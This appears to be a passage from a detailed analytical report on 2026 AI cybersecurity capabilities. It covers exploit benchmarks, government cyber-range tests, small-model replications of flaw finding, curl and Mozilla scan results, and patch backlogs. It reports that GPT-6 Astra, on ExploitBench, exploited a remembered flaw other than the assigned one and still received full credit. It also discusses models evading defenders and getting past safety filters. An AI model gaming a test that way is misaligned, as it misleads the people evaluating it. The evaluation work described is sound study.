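| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. So Irregular did not predict well which challenges these models would find difficult. The Elite challenges may be much harder, but Irregular does not say how many there are, and no successes in five attempts would be much weaker evidence of this than no successes in fifty.

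The browser tests allow the most direct comparison with OpenAI. In Irregular's test, Astra could run its own commands inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that would normally contain them. In OpenAI's test, the sandbox was on and Astra escaped it. The difference may come from the browser, which neither company named, or from the help Astra received. Security experts directed OpenAI's tests, while Irregular describes giving Astra an objective. Astra may be able to defeat a hardened browser only when experts choose where it should look.

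The word "hardened" also seems to have different meanings. OpenAI used it for systems with extra protections switched on. Irregular did not define "fully hardened", but the phrase suggests a target with every available protection in place. Zero Energy was hardened in another sense, as a whole network that followed many good security practices but had nobody watching it. A model could therefore break into systems that OpenAI or AISI would call hardened and still fail against those that Irregular has in mind.

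Irregular's result is consistent with the Critical rating, but it shows that a model can receive that rating and still fail often. Astra left 140 of the 226 challenges unsolved. Someone who read "many" or "hardened" in OpenAI's rule strictly could reasonably have withheld the rating in September.

Zero Energy later provided evidence for the other way of earning the rating, a complete attack of a new kind on a hardened target. According to Thesis9, AISI believes its results show this ability. Whether they do depends again on what "hardened" means. The results are strong evidence if it refers to how well the owner has set up the network, but they leave the question open if a hardened target must also have people who notice and respond to an intruder.

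### What a security team might change

A long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. Suppose an intruder has to take 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and the security team has a 5% chance of noticing each one. The intruder's chance of getting through unnoticed is then 0.95³², or about 19%. If the team has only a 1% chance of noticing each step, the intruder's chance rises to 72%. So a model that completes every step in an unwatched range could still fail most of the time against an alert team.

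Irregular did test evasion, the skill of avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of these tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51%, so Astra was apparently no stealthier, although it was much better at most other things, including breaking in. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an openly available set of ranges, gave similar results for earlier models in June. The models left warning signs when defenders were active and set off honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to reveal intruders. They also often failed to continue an attack after breaking into the first machine, and their results varied between runs. The Zero Energy results suggest that Astra has largely overcome these last two weaknesses, but AISI's test could not show whether it is better at staying hidden.

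A model may not need to be very stealthy if nobody is paying attention. CISA (2023) described an exercise in which its own team attacked a large organisation with permission. The organisation had mature security but never detected the team, even when the team tried to provoke a response. Extra login checks did keep the team out of one important business system. The exercise involved one organisation and skilled human attackers, so it does not give a detection rate for AI attacks. It does show that an organisation with a security team can still fail to notice an intruder. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day.

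## What can people without access learn from public models and tests?

AISI, XBOW and Irregular could test restricted models because the developers gave them access. Other researchers have had to work indirectly, by giving public models the code in which Mythos Preview found flaws, comparing scores on shared tests, and combining many scores into a trend.

### Giving small models the same code

Within two days of Anthropic's April announcement, the security company AISLE published a test of whether finding the announced flaws required a model like Mythos Preview. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes giving eight small or cheap models the FreeBSD function that contained the 17-year-old flaw, with a short explanation of where the function's data came from. Each model answered once, without tools, and all eight reported the flaw. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens, while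 Anthropic charged $25 per million for the text that Mythos Preview read.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder because it depends on how the code compares very large numbers. Only one of the eight models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, explained the whole flaw. Kimi K2 explained much of it. Qwen3 32B had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly but described the OpenBSD code as robust.

Fort calls this unevenness a "jagged frontier", meaning that a model's size and price are poor guides to how well it will do on a particular security task. In a third test, more than 25 models read code that looks dangerous but is harmless. Several small models got it right, but every Anthropic model up to Claude Opus 4.5 got it wrong. The code came from a well-known public collection, so some models may have already seen the answer.

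### What happened with the corrected code

A reader named Chase Brower then gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the test with six models, running each three times on the flawed version and three times on the repaired one. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code and in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, and three models raised a false alarm in every run on the repaired code.

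A smoke alarm that never stops ringing also rings during every fire. To see how much a warning is worth, divide the rate of correct warnings by the rate of false ones:

(18/18) / (12/18) = 1.5

A warning from these models therefore multiplies the odds of a flaw by only 1.5. If 1 in 100 similar functions had such a flaw, a warning would raise the chance from 1% to about 1.5%.

This slightly understates the models' ability, because most of them correctly described the flaw in the unrepaired version but failed to detect that the repair had removed it. Fort also thinks the wording of the request probably pushed them towards reporting a flaw.

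### From one function to a whole system

FreeBSD's core consists of about 35,000 files. Anyone who hands a model the right function has already done most of the search and knows there is something to find. Fort acknowledged that the tests did not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw by themselves.

*AgentCyberRange*, the open set of cyber ranges, gives some idea of how much such help improves results. Its tasks include 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. *AgentCyberRange* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 16.1% of the web tasks when given only an application's address, and 33.0% when given more concrete hints, such as which pages had flaws and of what type. On tasks inside company-like networks, hints raised its success rate from 31.7% to 46.3%.

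Fort answers that ordinary software can do the narrowing down, so "the moat is the system, not the model". A moat is an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. AISLE sells such a system, so this conclusion also helps it market its product. But Fort published the models' full answers so readers can examine them, and added the embarrassing results on corrected code to the original article.

AISLE then tested the idea on whole systems. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a deliberately simple scanner that uses a cheap model to summarize each file's security risks and then look for flaws. The same model reviews each report several times and discards those it no longer judges correct. With GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model OpenAI then offered, the scanner covered FreeBSD's core in ten hours. This scan, another of OpenBSD and all the accompanying tests cost less than $100 in total.

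Hundreds of reports passed the model's own review. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 that looked most promising, with help from other AI tools, and found real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them. Another was a 26-year-old memory flaw, which FreeBSD's security team was still assessing when Fort wrote. The scan shows that a very cheap model can find real, unknown bugs in a large system without anyone choosing the code, though these bugs may have been less serious than the ones Anthropic described. The $100 figure excludes the labour of reviewing the reports.

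The scan did not test whether the cheap model would have found Mythos Preview's FreeBSD flaw among the 35,000 files. Fort tested this separately by running six models through the scanner on the one file that contained the flaw. They found it in 13 of 18 runs, and reported it in only 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file. The extra review had removed nearly all the false alarms about this flaw, but also some correct warnings. Qwen3 32B had recognised the flaw in all three runs when it saw the function alone, but found it in only one of three when it had to search the whole file.

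Fort argues that a full scan would give the same result, because the scanner treats each file separately. That is true of detection, but the report would also have had to rank among the 30 to 40, out of hundreds, that somebody read. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of the flaws that AISLE had previously found in the encryption library OpenSSL, and there were others that no model found.

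### An independent repetition

Niels Provos had a personal reason to investigate the OpenBSD flaw, since he had added the faulty code in November 1998. His APNIC Blog article describes a system in which one AI agent directs several others and keeps a written record of what they have tried. With Anthropic's public Sonnet 4.6, the system identified the flaw by reading the code but did not demonstrate it. Provos then used Opus 4.6, with some manual guidance, to find the exact conditions and crash a real copy of OpenBSD.

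Provos knew where the flaw was, so this too was a test of recognition rather than search. His later runs are better evidence because the system found unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects, at $30 to $150 per investigation with Anthropic's models. In one library, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw and built a demonstration of it, but Provos needed a stronger model and his own guidance to work out how serious it was. He is withholding the projects' names until they have fixes, so outsiders cannot check these findings yet.

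Together with AISLE's scans, this is good evidence that finding serious old flaws did not require Mythos Preview. But it doesn't show that the public models were equally good, because nobody compared them with Mythos Preview on the same code with the same budget. Fort also asked the small models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Their plans were plausible, but nobody tested them, and none of the models thought of the method Mythos Preview had used. Fort agreed that Mythos Preview stood out for its ability to devise exploits.

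### ExploitGym

Two public benchmarks from May 2026 directly measure how well models can build exploits. Anyone can read their tasks and rules, but only someone with access to a restricted model can run it on them.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 known flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to write an exploit that runs commands on a separate machine and retrieves a secret string.

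An attempt succeeds only if it retrieves the string by exploiting the flaw in question. Another AI model reads the record of the attempt to check that the exploit didn't use an easier flaw. Wang and colleagues first ran the tasks with several standard defences off, then repeated the successful ones with the defences on.

| Model | Successes with the intended flaw | Successes by any route | Intended-flaw successes that survived standard defences |
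|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 31% on the official measure, but by only 8% if any way of breaking in counts, as it would for an attacker. With the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeds more than twice as often as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12.

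The defences stopped most exploits, including all those by Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1. But the test probably understates what Mythos Preview can do with more time. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview was still adding successes at the end, whereas Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour.

Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's creators privately estimated that 60 to 70% can be exploited with the defences off. If the figure is 65%, or about 584 flaws, Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 27% of the exploitable flaws, compared with 17% of all 898.

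These results also depended on special access. Anthropic and OpenAI turned off their filters for the researchers, and Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials itself. When the researchers turned OpenAI's ordinary filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, and in 88% of cases the filters blocked it before it took any action. An outsider with a normal account would have found no exploit ability in GPT-5.5, one of the two strongest models in the test.

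### ExploitBench

ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work into 16 steps and records how far each model gets. Its 41 flaws are all in V8. The model receives a description of the flaw and the fix, which shows where the mistake was. It can take up to 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action. V8's own defences stay on. A program checks each step using secret values that change every time, so a model cannot pass by claiming success or copying an earlier answer.

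Each model made three attempts at each flaw, and Lee and Brumley counted the best result:

| What the model achieved | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 16 |
| Gained some control inside V8's protected memory | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Gained control beyond it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
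| Ran commands of its choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This explains how people could disagree so strongly about Mythos Preview. Testing whether models can trigger a flaw would show it moderately ahead of GPT-5.5, while testing for complete exploits would show it with 18 and GPT-5.5 with none.

GPT-5.5 completed one exploit when it worked through OpenAI's own programming tool, and the public leaderboard later listed two. On that leaderboard, Mythos Preview reached the top step on 21 flaws, counting runs with occasional prompts to keep going. The Decoder reported that, with such prompts, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 steps out of 16 and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51.

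Mythos Preview also cost about four times as much, averaging $204 per attempt compared with $51. Three attempts at each of 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 it fully exploited. Even the top step gives an attacker control of only about one browser tab, because V8 still runs inside Chrome's outer sandbox.

Anthropic ran its own models on this test too, then gave the results and full records to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Outsiders can read the records for the public models but not for Mythos Preview. This is still a much stronger check than Anthropic's Firefox count received, because people outside the company chose the tasks, wrote the scoring program and examined the attempts.

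### Astra's perfect score

By September, ExploitBench was saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's newer version of the benchmark, which uses 20 V8 flaws from June to August 2026, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%. Sol's score rose to 11.5% when OpenAI loosened the limit on turns.

Part of Astra's perfect score may come from memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same version of V8 and exploited that instead. It still got full marks because the scoring program checks what the exploit can do, not which flaw it uses. ExploitGym has a judge to detect when a model uses a flaw other than the one it was given.

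The other 61 percentage points were not necessarily due to memory, because the two scores measure different things. On the original test, OpenAI gives credit for partial progress and takes the best of five attempts. Partial credit matters for Sol's 78.5% but not for Astra's 100%, because Astra could reach 100% only by running its own commands on each of the 41 flaws at least once.

The five attempts could matter a great deal. The newer test counts only complete exploits, and 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8 flaws. Since a model cannot exploit 0.8 of a flaw, the score is presumably an average over repeated attempts. Suppose Astra had a 39% chance on every attempt at every flaw. Its chance of at least one success in five would then be

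1 − 0.61⁵ ≈ 0.92

and its best-of-five score would be about 92%. If it instead succeeded every time on the same eight flaws and never on the others, five attempts would help it no more than one, and its score would stay close to 40%. OpenAI has not published the results for each flaw, so outsiders cannot tell which case is nearer the truth. OpenAI also notes that some of the newer flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions.

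Other evidence suggests that these models do much more than remember. Cheng and colleagues report that for one ExploitBench flaw, Mythos Preview built a more reliable exploit than any that people had published. Lee and another expert had once discussed the same plan privately and dismissed it as too complex. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on its first try, compared with Sol's 55.9%. Memorised answers are unlikely because the test uses 19 privately written programs.

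The system card also describes the browser and operating-system tests behind Astra's Critical rating. OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but could not give it ideas or choose its direction, so expert guidance does not explain its escape from the browser's sandbox. Astra took 29 hours to break a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 to adapt its exploit to the official release. The card does not give the number of such searches that failed.

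### How old answers inflate a score

The longer the software flaws in a benchmark have been public, the more likely a new model's training data included the answers. A model with internet access may also look them up.

Suppose a test has 100 flaws, and a model can exploit 40% of those it has never seen. If it remembers working answers to 50 of the 100, it gets those 50 right and another 20 by its own ability, for a score of 70%. In general,

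score = m + (1 − m) × a

where m is the share of answers it remembers and a is its success rate on unfamiliar flaws. A better model that can exploit half of all unfamiliar flaws, but remembers only 20 answers, would score 60% and look worse. Newer models have usually had more chance to see the answers, so m tends to grow as a test gets older. Some of the apparent progress on an old benchmark may then be a change in m.

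Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tried to avoid the problem by using flaws whose answers nobody had published. Their five private test environments included flaws that they had reported to the software's makers but that were still unpatched. They also tested models on 209 publicly known memory flaws, where GPT-5.5 succeeded as an attacker in 201 cases (96%) and Claude Opus 4.7 in 167 (80%). In the private environments, seven other combinations of model and tool had average attack scores from 0.04 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1.

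The contrast does not measure how much memory inflates scores, because the two parts of the study used different models, tasks and scoring. An attack on a public flaw counted as soon as it reproduced the visible signs of the flaw, and the models received information about the crash they had to cause. The private tasks may also have been harder, as Heldt and colleagues state. They add that a flaw without a public answer could still have reached a model's training data another way.

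A cleaner test would give the same model two sets of flaws of equal difficulty, one public and one private, and score both the same way. But matching their difficulty is hard, and the private set loses its value once people publish its answers. Heldt and colleagues therefore keep their environments private and let other researchers apply to use them. This protects the test, but outsiders then need permission to use the questions, even when the model is public.

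### One index from fifteen tests

No single benchmark lasts long enough to show a trend over several years, and few models have been tested on every benchmark. Epoch AI's cyber index therefore puts about fifteen tests on one scale. Suppose model A scores 80% on an easy test and 40% on a medium one, while model B scores 70% on the medium test and 20% on a hard one. B did better on the medium test, so it would probably have scored above 80% on the easy one. The medium test also links the easy and hard tests, because both models took it. With enough such links, a statistical model can estimate the difficulty of every test and the ability of every model together.

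British and American government testers combine scores in a similar way. On their scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. For example, if a model solves half of the tasks of some type, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model that scores 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves about 91% of them.

Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend (90% range 3 to 13 months). It drew a straight line through the index since early 2025 and found when the line would reach the model's score.

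Much of the jump comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and a test in which models try to steal simulated money from financial programs. Epoch AI adjusted some scores for tasks that may be impossible. For example, it treated 65% as the maximum score on ExploitGym, and found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

But combining tests cannot remove an error they share. If models have memorized answers to old flaws on several benchmarks, the index rises too. Anthropic and OpenAI ran many of the tests themselves, and Epoch AI read some scores off published graphs. The range of 3 to 13 months may not account for these problems.

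Most of the index's tests require a model to exploit something, so the index provides little evidence about finding flaws. In June, Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI was therefore sure of a large advance only in building exploits. It thought Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws might be mainly fewer false positives and better judgement of severity. AISLE's and Provos's results fit this well.

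### How far behind are open-weight models?

Attackers can run an open-weight model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and avoid the developer's monitoring, so its rank understates how much it matters to them. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity.

The British and American institutes found an example of such a gap in a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on July 16 and planned to make it open-weight by July 27. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. It did not complete an exploit for any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models completed exploits for 20 on average.

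Kimi K3 came closer to the best American models on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with their 28.5, and took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, averaged 16 steps. By this measure, Kimi K3 was about five months behind, close to Epoch AI's estimate. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the network.

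The institutes called these results preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and their overall estimate of its ability rests on ExploitBench alone. Heldt and colleagues found a much smaller gap in their private environments, where Kimi K3 averaged 0.52 as an attacker, close to Claude Opus 5's 0.60 and far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.13. This suggests that the gap varies a lot with the task, but it does not overturn the larger estimate, because Sol's low score may partly reflect refusals and each average rests on only nine or ten comparisons.

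### How much time does restriction buy?

If the lag of 6 to 7 months held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar ability would have appeared between early October and early November 2026. Whether any had matched its ability to build exploits by then is unconfirmed. For GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, the same lag would give a date of March or April 2027. Anthropic's own forecast was wider, at 6 to 12 months.

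These dates assume that the gap stays the same and that Chinese developers keep releasing their models' weights. They also describe average ability. Restricting access delayed the finding of flaws very little, because GLM 5.1 and other cheap models could already find serious ones in the spring. The delay was longer for building exploits that work against standard defences, where the open-weight models in these tests were furthest behind.

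Attackers also don't have to wait for an open-weight model. GPT-5.5 was public, and with its filters turned off by OpenAI, it had about three quarters as many successes on ExploitGym as Mythos Preview. Restricting Mythos Preview gained much less than six months against attackers who can get around such filters.

Defenders cannot use all of the remaining time to search for flaws, because organisations still have to install the patches. An organisation that takes 180 days to do so would have remained exposed until October 4 to a flaw that its supplier fixed on April 7, the day Project Glasswing began. It would remain exposed until January 2027 to a flaw fixed three months later, and by then the head start would probably be over.

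## What happened when maintainers ran the models on their own code?

Maintainers can judge a model in a way that most outside testers cannot, because they know what their software is supposed to do, decide whether a reported flaw is real, and have to fix it if it is. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a tool for transferring data, while Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found.

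### One scan of curl

curl is free software that other programs use to send and fetch files over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, in more than twenty billion copies by its developers' estimate. A Linux Foundation project called Alpha-Omega arranged access to Mythos Preview for open-source developers, and it offered a place to Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl. Stenberg signed the contract, but weeks passed and the access never came. As Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, recounts, someone who already had the model eventually ran it on curl for him and sent the results.

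The scan results arrived on May 6. Mythos Preview had examined 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, although only the model had confirmed them. curl's security team reviewed the five for several hours and accepted one as a vulnerability, which it rated low severity. Three were false positives, because they described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug. The model also reported about twenty bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of those reports were wrong.

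Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that the model found more advanced flaws than earlier tools had. But he also wrote that all modern AI models are far better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers, and that any project that has not tried them will probably find a great many flaws when it does. Over the previous eight to ten months, curl had already made 200 to 300 fixes prompted by AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, probably including a dozen or more for real vulnerabilities.

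One scan by one person is weak evidence of what Mythos Preview could do at its best. According to the method note that Stenberg quoted, the model checked each suspected flaw by rereading the code, whereas Anthropic's own procedure also ran the program to see whether the flaw was real. Still, the scan probably missed many flaws. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old, and that AISLE had found six of the 18. Many of the 18 must have been in the code that Mythos Preview read in May.

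### A serious flaw in September

By the summer, reports were taking up so much of the curl team's time that it stopped accepting them for the month of July. Stenberg ignored one that reached his private address. The maintainers spent the month on holidays and on improvements they had been putting off, and Stenberg knew of no harm from the pause.

curl's October 14 release fixed 22 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that one of them was serious enough to bring the release forward. It was the first curl flaw since 2023 that the team had rated high, the second-highest of its four severity levels. The flaw could have let a malicious server run commands on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. Many conditions have to coincide for this to work, so Stenberg expected most attempts to only crash the program.

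Luna Tong, who worked for Anthropic, found the flaw with a tool called OSS Scanner, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Anthropic launched the tool publicly in October as a service that searches open-source projects with its strongest models. Tong reported the flaw on September 15, and the curl team confirmed it within hours. Stenberg praised her report, which included everything needed to reproduce the problem.

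Four months after Stenberg attributed the excitement to marketing, Anthropic's tools found the worst curl flaw in three years. This does not show how good Mythos Preview was in May, because Anthropic had newer models by September and Stenberg did not know which one the scanner used. AISLE remained well ahead in numbers, with 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person has ever found.

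### Forty-five reports in one email

curl joined OSS Scanner at the end of October. On November 5 the maintainers received an automatic email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, of which Anthropic's system had rated one medium and 44 low. They accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the matter backwards: its proposed repair would have created the very vulnerability it warned about.

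The scanner had found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but a vulnerability in only five (11%). Stenberg said the reports were high in quality but classified problems as vulnerabilities far too readily. He noted that the curl project had recently become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability, so somewhat more of the reports would have counted as vulnerabilities earlier in the year.

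Anthropic's own check of the scanner gave a far more favourable figure. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that professional penetration testers examined 97 findings from an early version, judged 85 good enough to disclose and 11 genuine but already known or repeated, and rejected one. But the findings came from 48 projects and the scanner had rated them all high or critical, while curl's were nearly all low. Anthropic also chose the testers, and maintainers apply their own rules about what counts as a vulnerability.

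### Mozilla, Cloudflare and the other partners

On May 22, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners in Project Glasswing had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in roughly a month, an average of about 200 each. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems. It considered 400 of them high or critical and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

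Mozilla's 271 vulnerabilities were in Firefox 150. Anthropic described this as more than ten times the number Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, which would mean 27 at most. But Anthropic had earlier sent Firefox's developers 112 real flaws from Opus 4.6, and 271 is only 2.4 times that number. The count of 27 or fewer presumably leaves out ordinary bugs or flaws that Mozilla fixed in other versions, so the size of the increase depends on which flaws are counted.

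Anthropic relayed these results from its partners, and the figure of ten thousand flaws calls for the most caution because Anthropic did not say who rated their severity. In its separate scan of open-source projects, reviewers had by then examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 (62%) as high or critical. If the partners also relied on the model's ratings, a similar correction would leave a little over six thousand high or critical flaws.

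### Why the results differ so much

A model can only find the flaws that earlier searches have left in the code. Suppose two programs each started with 100 flaws, and a model finds 60% of the flaws in any code it reads. It finds 60 in the program that nobody has searched. If earlier tools have already removed 90 flaws from the other program, the model finds about six of the remaining ten, and probably fewer, because those are the flaws the earlier tools could not find.

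curl resembles the second program. Its developers have rewritten the average line four times, and fuzzers, paid auditors and several AI tools have all been through the code. The scan report itself remarked that finding anything in the most heavily used parts was unlikely, and the model found nothing there. Cloudflare's internal systems are closer to the first program, since few people outside the company can read their code.

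This explanation fits Firefox less well. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, even though it had searched the browser with Opus 4.6 only two versions earlier. A browser is much larger than curl and must handle whatever a web page contains, so there was more to find. Mythos Preview may also be better than Opus 4.6, but Mozilla may have searched much harder the second time.

The model's ability is hard to separate from the effort put into the search in nearly all of these figures, as it was in Epoch AI's count of catalogued flaws. Anthropic gave the partners credits and wrote in June that each had begun using the model on a large scale within weeks. To measure the model's contribution alone, Mozilla would have to run Opus 4.6 on the same version of Firefox with the same budget. Anthropic's published figures for Mozilla and Cloudflare include neither the cost of the search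 nor the staff time.

The same problem weakens Stenberg's comparison. Several engineers worked on curl for about a year to find AISLE's 35 vulnerabilities, while Mythos Preview's one came from a single scan. The totals show that AISLE's work helped curl more, but not which model is better at analyzing code.

### From candidate to patch

The partners' repairs happen mostly out of sight, but Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source flaws that its own staff and contractors handle. On November 2, Anthropic gave these figures for Mythos Preview and its other models together:

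| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Answered by the maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched by the maintainer | 629 |

A candidate is any unchecked crash or suspected flaw from a model, so 37,966 is not a count of vulnerabilities. The outside firms had looked at 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those. That rate includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, and it gives little information about the other 83%.

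The largest delay comes before maintainers are told about a bug. The firms had not reviewed more than 31,000 candidates, and 4,147 more findings had been confirmed than had been reported after review. Some of these were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that it and its contractors have confirmed many real bugs that they have lacked the capacity to report.

The totals from the spring show how the rest of the process has kept up. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, has a copy of the first ones:

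| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that had received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of findings patched doubled, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic's reports grew by about 149 a week and the known patches by about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 findings outstanding in November, even if no more arrived. That estimate is too high, because some of the findings are false positives or ordinary bugs and Anthropic does not learn of every repair. Even so, the figures show that flaws are being found much faster than they are being repaired.

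### Were 217 flaws fixed, or 629?

In November, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity gave a much lower number of repairs, which many people repeated. He counted the entries in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, its public list of hashes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that of 7,349 entries, 217 were marked fixed and 4,866 more had been reported to maintainers. Another 193 were waiting to be reported, 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

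The 217 findings marked fixed and the 4,866 others total 5,083, close to the 5,087 reported findings in Anthropic's totals. The two sides therefore roughly agree on how many findings maintainers received, but differ on how many have been repaired. KIberblick, a German technology site, found that Anthropic counts 629 findings as patched, while the ledger marks 217 of those as fixed. The other 412 are unrepaired in Garrity's count.

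The most likely reason is a delay in updating the ledger. Anthropic names the affected project only when the disclosure period ends, which can be weeks after the patch, and the ledger probably does not show a flaw as fixed before then. This would also explain the most damaging part of VulnCheck's criticism, that Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes since September. Over the same period, Anthropic's own total of patched findings rose by 208, from 421 (the figure Garrity noted in September) to 629.

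Even the 629 may be too low. Some maintainers repair a flaw without announcing it or replying to Anthropic, so the company has to use Claude to search for the patch. According to its notes on the dashboard, Anthropic counts a finding as patched only if the patch came after the report, which excludes flaws that somebody else had already repaired. Maintainers may also file the repair as an ordinary bug fix. By the time Stenberg described the November batch, curl had dealt with 30 of the batch's 41 real problems, but only five of the 41 were classed as vulnerabilities.

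The patched share also depends on which total is used. Of the reported findings, 12% had been patched. VulnCheck got 0.6% by dividing the 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates, but most of those had not been reported to anyone, so maintainers had no chance to act on them. More than half of the reported findings had entered the ledger after early September, so their maintainers had probably had less than the usual 90 days to fix them.

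Other parts of VulnCheck's criticism are better supported. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. According to Anthropic's notes, a duplicate is a bug that Anthropic itself had recorded twice. The company had already sent many of these repeats to maintainers, and it lowered its total of reported findings in November when it noticed. Most of the duplicates are therefore not examples of what Garrity had warned about, which was that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the flaw first.

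Garrity also found that only 442 of the 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 credited Anthropic, and that attackers were known to have used two of them. These figures fairly rebut the most sweeping claims about Glasswing, but the 442 leave out flaws that partners fixed privately. Little exploitation is also what defenders hope for when they publish a flaw together with its patch. The ledger lists only 217 CVEs, less than half of Garrity's count, so it is missing some of Anthropic's contributions. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, as KIberblick points out, and gains attention from disputing a famous project's numbers.

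Even after a maintainer releases a patch, users remain exposed until they install it. In 2026 a large American power company asked Stenberg's team to update an old copy of curl that its scanner had found on a Windows computer. The team could not help, because thousands of Windows programs include their own copy of curl and only the supplier of the program in question could replace that copy safely. The power company first had to work out which program the copy belonged to.

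### Who does the repairs

Companies have patched their own code much faster than open-source projects have. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks through its product Claude Security. On the same day, it counted 97 patched open-source findings. Anthropic explained that the companies used their own staff, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and go through coordinated disclosure. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

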